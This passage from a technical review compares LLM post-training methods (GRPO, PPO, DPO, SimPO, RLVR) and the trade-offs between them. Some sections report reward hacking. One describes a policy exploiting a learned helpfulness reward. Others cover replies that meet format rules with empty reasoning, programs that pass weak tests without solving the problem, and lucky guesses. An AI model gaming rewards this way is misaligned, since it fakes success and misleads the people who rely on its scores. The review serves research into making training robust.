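DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that policies exploit the reward models' errors during long training runs, and because retraining those models takes a lot of compute. It later saw this exploitation in R1's final stage, which used a learned reward for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

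DeepSeek also compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, a common default, but came close with λ at 1, where the value model supplies only a baseline. This agrees with what Ahmadian and colleagues found for preference rewards. DeepSeek's explanation is that a model often reverses itself during a long chain of reasoning, so it is hard to predict from a partial reply whether the final answer will be right.

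### Hard-to-read reasoning and mixed languages

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of the base model's training data. A reward for correct answers does not penalise this. Replies in Mistral's early runs also mixed English, Chinese and Russian words.

For the full R1 model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, which people and a language model produced by rewriting R1-Zero's correct solutions in a conversational style. R1 came to write "I" where R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. DeepSeek chose this style because users find it more engaging, but warns that it may also lead them to trust the model more than they should.

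A stage of RLVR followed, with an extra reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. The scores show what each step changed:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after fine-tuning on readable examples | R1 after its reasoning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Codeforces (percentile among human competitors) | 80.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
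| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |

Fine-tuning on a small set of examples doubled the AlpacaEval 2 score but lowered the AIME score by 19 points. The reasoning stage recovered most of the loss in mathematics but improved scores on the two tests of general replies much less. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell slightly.

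To fix this, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. The resulting model could also reason in languages outside that set.

### Faults in GRPO's averages

Some of the growth in reply length may come from GRPO's formula. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that dividing by the number of tokens in each reply favours short replies among the correct ones and long replies among the wrong ones. A wrong reply with an advantage of −0.58 receives a push of −0.0058 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.00058 if it has 1,000.

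Dividing by the standard deviation creates a second bias. It gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or nearly never solves, because the rewards in those groups vary least. Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops both divisions. This stopped wrong replies from growing steadily longer, and it did not reduce accuracy.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, keeps the standard deviation but gives every token in the group equal weight. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and added its changes to GRPO one at a time:

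| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore replies cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 | 38% |
| Penalise replies gradually as they near the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace groups that are all right or all wrong | 50% |

DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model in twice as many steps. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the team made the changes, but replacing uniform groups brought the largest one. Replacing them also means generating replies that the software then discards. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), which describes an open model for businesses, reports that choosing prompts adaptively cut the time per training step by 53%.

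### Removing the KL penalty

DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Magistral also set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty and with it the reference policy. The table traces the networks that each method keeps, with memory for a 7-billion-parameter policy under the 16-byte rule:

| Method | Source of the reward | Networks | Memory | Generates new replies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Reward model | Policy, value, reference, reward | 252 GB | Yes |
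| Tülu 3's RLVR | Verifier | Policy, value, reference | 238 GB | Yes |
| GRPO | Verifier | Policy, reference | 126 GB | Yes |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | Verifier | Policy | 112 GB | Yes |
| DPO | Policy's log-ratio to the reference | Policy, reference | 126 GB | No |
| SimPO | Policy's average log-probability | Policy | 112 GB | No |

Pairwise methods and RLVR both ended up with a single network, but they differ in the data and sampling they need. DPO and SimPO avoid generating replies but need a judgement for every pair. RLVR needs only answers or tests, but Lambert notes that GRPO usually samples far more replies per prompt than training with a reward model does. The reference policy is part of the reward in DPO, so removing it changes which replies score higher, whereas in GRPO it appears only in the penalty, and removing it leaves the rewards unchanged.

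The three recipes give different reasons for dropping the KL penalty, which keeps a model close to its starting behaviour. DAPO argues that a model learning long reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. Mistral saw the same movement and judged that the second copy of the model, which the penalty requires, was not worth the extra computation. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule for checking answers, unlike a reward model, works equally well on unfamiliar replies, so the model being trained need not stay near its starting point.

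The argument from movement is weak, because a penalty that fails to restrain the policy may be too small. Liu and colleagues' argument is better, but it covers only one of the penalty's functions. In Tülu 3's tests, average scores across all benchmarks generally fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, even though the verifier stayed as accurate as before. The verifier's rewards covered only three kinds of task and did not protect other skills.

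DeepSeek kept a small penalty, with β at 0.001, and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. This limits how far the policy moves between replacements but lets it move a long way over the whole run. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends similar resets for long runs. In its experiments, the penalty preserved variety in the policy's replies more strongly and stably than DAPO's changes alone. With a fixed reference, however, the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and progress slowed.

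Removing the penalty can also make training fail outright. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on spatial questions about videos collapsed easily without the penalty, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the cause may lie in its particular task.

With learned rewards, resets have another benefit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that they worked better than either a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time, and attributed this to keeping the policy near replies that the reward model had already scored reliably.

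### How verifiers fail

A verifier can reject a correct answer because of how the policy wrote it. Tülu 3 reports that looking for the final answer in three formats instead of one sometimes raised a model's MATH score by as much as 10 points. During training, if the verifier rejects one of the two correct replies in the group of eight, that reply's advantage changes from +1.73 to −0.38, and the update makes the reply less likely instead of more likely.

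The DAPO team avoided most formatting problems by rewriting questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. This makes answers easy to compare, but a wrong answer can be marked correct. For example, the correct answer (3 + √5)/2 and the wrong answer (2 + √5)/3 both become 10.

Sometimes the reference answer is wrong. Mistral removed problems where most of a model's replies agreed with one another but not with the reference. This filter removes many faulty problems, but probably also some sound ones on which the model keeps making the same mistake.

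The answers to other questions are easy to guess. DeepSeek's training data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options. With four options, random guessing gets two out of eight replies right on average, and GRPO would give those two lucky replies the same +1.73 as two careful solutions. Mistral rewrote its multiple-choice problems without the options.

A program can pass its tests without solving the problem. One of Lambert's examples checks a Fibonacci function at three inputs, 0, 1 and 10, so a program that stored those three results would pass. DeepSeek had a language model write harder tests for more than 7,600 contest problems. DeepSeek discarded any test that known correct programs failed, and kept sets of tests that caught known faulty programs.

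Rewards for format and length are particularly easy to exploit. In the experiments on spatial questions, some replies satisfied the format rule with an empty reasoning section followed by an answer. When the team also rewarded length, the policy began adding more empty tags.

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes measures only part of what users want. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists side effects including overconfidence and a reduced willingness to decline to answer. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else would encourage both, since "I don't know" gets the same reward as a wrong guess.

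### Does RLVR add abilities?

RLVR clearly makes models more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them anything new or only makes them more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. One way to investigate is to give the model many attempts at each problem and measure *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k replies is correct.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After RLVR, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 10.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the base model would almost certainly solve A and have a 92% chance of solving B. Its average pass@256 is therefore 96%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

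Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO, RLOO and DAPO, gave similar results.

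Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 GSM8K questions that were hardest for the base model among those it solved. For 24 of them, at least one reply contained correct reasoning. Base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could have produced the same reasoning.

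Other evidence points the same way. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used them more often, but replies containing them were not necessarily more accurate. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training text contained a good deal of worked reasoning, including answers from OpenAI's models. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training on arithmetic changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but not its internal representations of reasoning errors.

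The main counterargument is that a falling pass@256 can hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A noticeable share became solvable during training, both among problems like the training data and on a separate benchmark. As training continued, however, other problems became unsolvable and increasingly offset the gain. Training only on problems for which none of eight replies was correct raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. The decline that Yue and colleagues observed may therefore come largely from continuing to train on problems the policy can already solve.

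The base model may still have had a small chance of solving the newly solved problems. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Whether raising such a small probability counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that getting better at simple steps can let a model solve long problems that were previously out of reach. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will get all ten right 0.6% of the time. Raising the success rate for each step to 95% raises the overall rate to 60%, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

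*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved. Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, many of them trained on GSM8K and MATH problems, so they do not establish a limit for larger models trained on harder problems. Researchers agree more widely that the base model needs some chance of success. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model already gives the desired solutions a reasonable probability. If every answer in every group is wrong, GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Developers can then use distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation did enlarge the range of problems a model could solve.

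## What equal-conditions comparisons found

A developer choosing a training method needs to know how much the loss function matters compared with model size, preference data and the use of fresh replies. Papers that introduce a method rarely settle this, because each team picks its own models, data and settings. A few studies held those conditions fixed and changed one thing at a time.

### PPO and DPO on the same preferences

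In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B with DPO separately on each of 14 public preference datasets and tested the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model averaged 56.8 across the categories. After DPO, the average ranged from 51.5 with votes from Chatbot Arena's users to 61.0 with UltraFeedback. Most of the drop with the Arena votes came from safety, where the score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. More preference pairs did not reliably improve the average. About 9,300 pairs from HelpSteer gave 58.0, and 158,530 pairs from Anthropic's conversations gave 58.1.

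The team then ran PPO on five of the datasets. They trained each reward model on exactly the pairs that DPO used, and trained the policy on the same prompts.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's conversations | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. The best and worst datasets in the table are 6.3 points apart under either method. A small change to the labels improved DPO's score by as much as the average gain from switching to PPO. UltraFeedback rates each reply on several qualities and overall. Ranking replies by the average of the separate ratings, instead of the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0.

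PPO's lead over DPO was largest in coding, at 2.9 points. PPO also led by an average of 2.3 points in safety, though this lead came entirely from the Chatbot Arena data, and by 1.3 points in reasoning. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their steps on mathematics problems, which may explain part of the reasoning lead. DPO led by 2.5 points in truthfulness.

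Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion one raised the overall average after PPO only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because GSM8K rose from 53% to 58%. The difference was larger when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 replies, which gained 10.3 points over the starting model with the larger reward model and 5.8 with the smaller. When the PPO prompts came from GSM8K's own training set, PPO with the larger reward model raised the GSM8K score to 62%, from 46% before preference training.

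Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, found a wider gap in programming. They gave PPO a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. They also tried *iterative DPO*, in which the model writes new replies, a program or reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. All of these runs started from Code Llama 34B after supervised fine-tuning:

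| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38.6% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| Offline DPO | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

For APPS, each score is the share of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and the software filtered them with the public tests and submitted 10.

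Offline DPO scored zero because the model had begun to write meaningless snippets of code. That probably reflects a failed run more than a limit of the method. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on LeetCode programming problems, and its average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 30.2%.

PPO needed careful tuning to outperform iterative DPO. With a batch size of 64, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, less than half the starting model's score, and a comparison at that setting would have strongly favoured iterative DPO. Rescaling the advantages within each batch raised PPO's score to 38.1%. A larger batch then raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference policy towards the trained policy raised it to 44.4%.

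In dialogue, with Llama 2 7B, the methods were closer. In comparisons between PPO and offline DPO, GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 42% of the time and DPO's 30%. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% of comparisons and lost 28%.

In a safety test by Xu and colleagues, the source of the training replies made a large difference to DPO's results. Offline DPO produced safe replies 55.4% of the time, or 71.8% when the model was first fine-tuned on safe replies from the same dataset. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but a separate scoring model rated its replies much less helpful than PPO's.

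### The same loss with stored and fresh replies

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used IPO's loss for both offline and *online* (on-policy) training. This separated the effect of fresh replies from that of the loss.

An 11-billion-parameter model, used in place of a human judge, labelled pairs of replies from four datasets covering summaries, general chat, helpfulness and harmlessness. The offline policy trained directly on these labels. For the online policy, the team used the same labels to train a preference model, which then judged new pairs that the policy generated during training. The policy and the preference model each had 770 million parameters.

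At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the online policy generally won more comparisons, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, since the team searched over learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline policy but used one fixed setting for the online one. The comparison leaves out the extra computation that online training requires.

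Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. To check whether the cause was online training's more varied replies, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. This helped little, except on the chat data. Heavy shuffling did harm but light shuffling did not, so replies apparently need to come from roughly the current policy. An offline policy also barely improved when it trained on pairs from the finished online policy, even though those replies were much better. Pairs worked best when at least one reply came from the policy's own starting point.

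The offline policies wrote worse replies than the online ones, even though they were better at identifying the better stored reply, which is what the offline loss measures. When the team used the policies as classifiers, the offline ones chose correctly 60% to 70% of the time and the online ones no more than about half the time. Training also lowered the probability of the chosen replies, an effect called likelihood displacement, most sharply for the offline policies. Larger policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. All of these were T5 models, an older design, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over to current models.

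### Semi-online training

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, explored the range between offline and online training. One copy of the model writes replies while another trains, and the writing copy receives the latest weights after every s updates. Training is fully online when s = 1, offline when the writing copy never receives new weights, and *semi-online* in between.

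The team started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics, a program checked answers to problems from the NuminaMath collection. DPO trained on one correct and one wrong reply, picked at random, and skipped any problem that lacked either. For chat, the prompts were opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the replies. DPO paired the highest- and lowest-scoring replies, while GRPO used the scores themselves. This version of GRPO left out both divisions that Dr. GRPO drops.

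The table gives accuracy on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and on unseen NuminaMath problems, then two chat scores judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

| Method | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
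| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Switching from offline to online DPO added 5 points on MATH500 and 23 on AlpacaEval 2. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed the MATH500 score by less than a point. On Arena-Hard, GRPO scored 3.9 points higher than online DPO with GPT-4o as the judge, but online DPO scored higher, 60.1 to 55.0, with an older version of GPT-4 as the judge. Offline DPO scored lower than both with either judge.

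Semi-online DPO did about as well as online DPO on most of these tests, which fits Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. It can also be faster, because the copies that write replies can generate them for the next s updates in parallel, without waiting for new weights. In chat, s = 100 made training unstable. Those runs had only 1,000 prompts, so 32 updates covered them all.

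Lanchantin and colleagues found that further changes to the loss made no noticeable difference in mathematics. They tried pairing every correct reply with every wrong one, adding GRPO's loss to DPO's, and adding an SFT term. Some less prominent settings mattered more. When the reference policy stayed fixed during online training on mathematics, replies could become extremely short and accuracy fell. Updating the reference along with the copy of the model that generates replies prevented this. Raising a small constant in the Adam optimiser reduced sudden failures.

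### Transfer between mathematics and chat

Lanchantin and colleagues also tested each model on the kind of task it had not trained on, and then combined the two kinds. All the training in this table used online DPO, with GPT-4o again judging the chat replies:

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
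| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat alone lowered the model's MATH500 score by 12 points. Training on mathematics alone did not harm chat performance and may have helped slightly. When the model trained on mathematics first and then on chat, its mathematics score ended 14 points below where it started, while the reverse order preserved most of the gain. A model trained on both kinds of prompt in every batch came within 1.4 points of the mathematics-only model on MATH500 and scored slightly higher on chat than the chat-only model.

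The chat scores of the combined runs are not directly comparable with the chat-only score. The chat-only run had 1,000 prompts and 1,500 updates, while the run that added chat after mathematics had 100,000 prompts and up to ten times as many updates. The extra chat training could explain much of the latter run's score of 78.8, but not why the chat model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 62.8 to 71.9 after a second stage of only mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and programming questions, on which a verifier gives better guidance than a reward model.

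### GRPO as a form of DPO

There is a mathematical reason for online DPO and GRPO to give such similar results. Suppose that m of the K replies in a group are correct and n are wrong. GRPO's advantages are then √(n/m) for each correct reply and −√(m/n) for each wrong one. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) derives the resulting update, ignoring clipping and treating each reply as a single action:

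(√(mn) / K) × [average ∇ log π of correct replies − average ∇ log π of wrong replies]

The bracket is an average over every pair of one correct and one wrong reply. The earlier group of eight replies, two of them correct, has 12 such pairs. The factor in front is √12 / 8 = 0.433, so each pair adds ∇ log π(correct) − ∇ log π(wrong) with a weight of 0.433/12 = 0.036. DPO's update adds the same difference for each pair, but with a weight of β × σ(−margin).

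GRPO and DPO therefore update the model in the same directions but weight pairs of replies differently. GRPO gives every pair in a group the same weight, which depends on how many replies were correct, whereas DPO's weight depends on each pair's margin. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) likewise describes GRPO as a weighted contrastive loss on replies from the previous policy. Both results assume that rewards are either right or wrong. With graded scores from a reward model, a pair's weight in GRPO also grows with the difference between its two scores.

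GRPO may not need large groups if its learning signal comes from comparing pairs of replies. In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO with two replies per prompt performed as well as GRPO with 16, using an eighth of the replies and over 70% less training time. When only one of the two replies is correct, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. But according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this works best on problems the policy solves 30% to 70% of the time. At a success rate of 50%, half of all pairs contain one correct and one wrong reply. At 10%, only 18% of pairs contain both kinds, compared with 81% of groups of 16.

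The equivalence covers a single update on a given set of replies, so it doesn't make offline DPO equivalent to GRPO. In the Meta team's mathematics tests, offline DPO scored 4 points lower than GRPO on MATH500, and the gap disappeared once DPO trained on fresh replies.

### Twenty DPO variants and four model sizes

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons, with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models. All the methods used the same code and the 7,473 GSM8K training problems. The preference pairs came from a model's own attempts at those problems, while supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's reference solutions.

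In one part of the study, Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. ORPO scored highest, at 53.9%, and SimPO lowest, at 38.2%. With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, so Li divided the threshold by 19. By that standard, none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse.

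This is weaker than showing that the alternatives are no better. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. With five runs each, an equally variable method would need a lead of roughly six points to pass the stricter test, so the test could easily miss a real gain of three or four. Li estimates the effect of the loss function at about one point, which is hard to reconcile with averages that ranged from 41.7% to 53.9% even without SimPO.

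SimPO's settings were also unusual. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, the chosen reply's average log-probability had to exceed the rejected reply's by γ/β = 5, which would make its typical token about 150 times as probable. Meng and colleagues' settings for their best-labelled chat data required a difference of 0.3, or a probability ratio of about 1.35.

Another part of the study compared methods at four model sizes. The first four columns count an answer only if it is in the required format, while the last also accepts correct answers in other formats:

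| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO went from last place at the three smaller sizes to first at 7 billion parameters. Li attributes the reversal to scale. The 7-billion-parameter runs also differed in using LoRA, but at 3 billion parameters LoRA and full training gave similar scores.

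The last column suggests that formatting accounts for much of the reversal. When answers in any format count, DPO leads SimPO by 4 points, and SimPO is only just ahead of supervised fine-tuning. Formatting also explains the strange dip at 3 billion parameters. Before training, that model answered 62.9% of the questions correctly but put few of the answers in the required form.

SimPO's 2-point lead under strict marking is also uncertain. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so chance alone could produce a gap of that size. Li discovered a bug that kept the training data in the same order, which made supposedly independent runs identical. After correcting it, Li repeated the main runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion, but none at 7 billion, so each 7-billion result comes from effectively one run.

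GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters, which Li takes as partial evidence against their equivalence. But the DPO in that comparison was offline, so the gap may come from the replies each method trained on instead of the loss. GRPO also took 2.8 GPU-hours, against 0.33 for DPO. At half a billion parameters, GRPO used far more compute than DPO and did slightly worse.

A poor choice of online loss lowered scores much more. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with CISPO, a version of GRPO that clips differently, scored 5% after its training broke down numerically, compared with 31% for the untrained model.

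On MATH, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of one another. All of them had trained only on GSM8K, so this shows how little of the difference carried over to harder problems, but not how the methods would compare after training on such problems. The study has one author, used one model family, and did not test chat or programming.

### DPO and SimPO with equal tuning

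Matrenok and colleagues gave each method the same search over settings and data, training 225 models per method. They used Llama 8B and Mistral 7B with two chat datasets. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was higher than DPO's by 7.6, 1.9 and 1.5 points in three of the four model-dataset combinations and equal in the fourth. This mostly supports SimPO's original chat results. On LeetCode, DPO did better, scoring 30.2%, while SimPO scored 22.3%, barely above the starting model.

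The best source of replies depended on the dataset. The Magpie-Air dataset contained replies from a stronger model than the one being trained, and most methods did best by learning from those replies. UltraFeedback's replies were worse than the starting model's own, and most methods did best with new replies written by the starting model.

The team's own method, QRPO, trains on scores instead of pairs. It replaces a reply's reward with the share of the reference policy's replies that score no higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the normalising term Z(x), which DPO has to cancel, equals β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. QRPO scored 32.7% on LeetCode and matched or slightly beat both DPO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four combinations.

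### Which choices to make first

For mathematics, a developer should start with the most capable model the budget allows. Before any further training, Qwen 2.5 scored 45 points higher on GSM8K at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, a larger gain than any training method produced at either size. In Lanchantin and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 67.2% on MATH500 without further training, above every trained 8-billion-parameter model. Size matters less when a judge compares chat responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the same 70-billion-parameter model won 43.5% of comparisons, while the 8-billion-parameter model won 62.8% after online DPO on chat.

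The data and rewards come next, and they should cover every skill the model needs to keep. A developer who wants a model to be good at both chat and mathematics should train on the two together or train on mathematics last, because training on chat last undid the gains in mathematics.

After that, fresh replies are usually worth the extra compute. Refreshing the copy of the model that writes them every ten updates gives most of the benefit. If even that takes too much compute, the starting model can write one set of replies before training, unless a stronger model's replies are already available.

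It makes sense to tune the learning rate, β and batch size before choosing a loss, because poor settings can make any of these methods look bad. Plain DPO is a sensible default for preference pairs, and SimPO is worth trying for chat. For checkable answers, online DPO and GRPO perform similarly enough that developers can use whichever is more convenient. Any final comparison should use the model size that the developer plans to release and give credit for correct answers in any format.

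## Deciding which reward a task allows

In comparisons so far, changing the data or the source of replies usually affected a model's scores more than changing the loss did. Similarly, developers train reasoning mainly against verifiers and voice mainly on preference data because the two tasks allow different rewards.

A developer can sort tasks by asking how anyone would recognise a good reply:

| How to recognise a good reply | Example | Usual reward |
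|---|---|---|
| A program can check it | Add up the primes below 20 | A verifier |
| An expert can list what it should contain | Recommend a safe dose of a drug | A rubric, marked by a judge model |
| People can only compare it with other replies | Reassure a user who is panicking about a presentation | Preference pairs, or a reward model trained on them |

The usual explanations for separating voice training from verifiable-reward reasoning are that verifiers hold up under longer training, that reasoning needs fresh solutions, and that style has no right answer. The second has the least evidence behind it.

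### How much training a reward can withstand

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, including those that score highly by mistake. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 replies to a hard problem and 10 are correct. A perfect verifier passes only those 10. A scorer that also gives full marks to 1% of the wrong replies passes about 10 more, so about half of the replies that training reinforces are wrong. If the wrong replies are easier to produce, for example because they all use the same trick, they can replace the correct ones while the measured reward keeps rising.

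DeepSeek's experience fits this account. R1-Zero's accuracy rose over 10,400 steps of training against a verifier, whereas training in R1's final stage over-optimised a learned reward for helpfulness.

Accuracy is what matters, so unit tests that pass 1% of faulty programs have the same weakness as the scorer in the example. High accuracy is easier to achieve in mathematics, where the verifier only has to compare final answers.

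### Fresh replies help chat as well

A fixed set of preference pairs contains only solutions that some person or model has already written. Fresh replies from the policy can add new ones, and they help in mathematics, but in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests they raised chat scores by much more. The need for fresh replies therefore can't explain why reasoning training separated from voice training.

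It is puzzling that fresh replies help when a reward model labels them. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the reward model learns from the same preference pairs that DPO would use, so neither its scores nor the policy's new samples can add information about people's preferences. Under ideal conditions, DPO and training with a reward model lead to the same policy, as Shi and colleagues also found.

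In practice, they found that online training clearly outperformed offline training. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss for both methods. The offline policy learned directly from human preference pairs. For the online policy, they trained a reward model on those pairs, sampled 25 summaries of each post, and made new pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of online training also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human labels.

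Tang and colleagues concluded from similar results that replies from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this does not explain how such replies help when their labels contain no new information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results, so the number of samples does not seem to explain the benefit either.

### Judging can be easier to learn than writing

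Swamy and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning helps when judging a reply is simpler than producing one. In a maze, one of their examples, a model can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but it has to know the right direction at every junction to find one. With limited data, training is more likely to produce a model that judges routes well than one that finds them well, and reinforcement learning can then use the judge to find the route.

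The same would apply to summaries if they are easier to judge than to write, and one experiment suggests they are. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not noticeably better.

The team then tested two tasks where judging should be no easier than writing, because they expected online training to lose its advantage there. The first was writing two-word summaries, which requires almost no planning, and online training improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a human reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A judge would have to know the reference to apply this measure, and a model that knew the reference could copy it. Online training brought no improvement on this task.

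These results fit the theory, but the ROUGE-L result has another possible explanation. Nobody can predict a particular person's wording from a Reddit post, so the reward model's scores may have been too inaccurate to help. The experiments also cover only summaries, so they do not test the theory on mathematics or long conversations.

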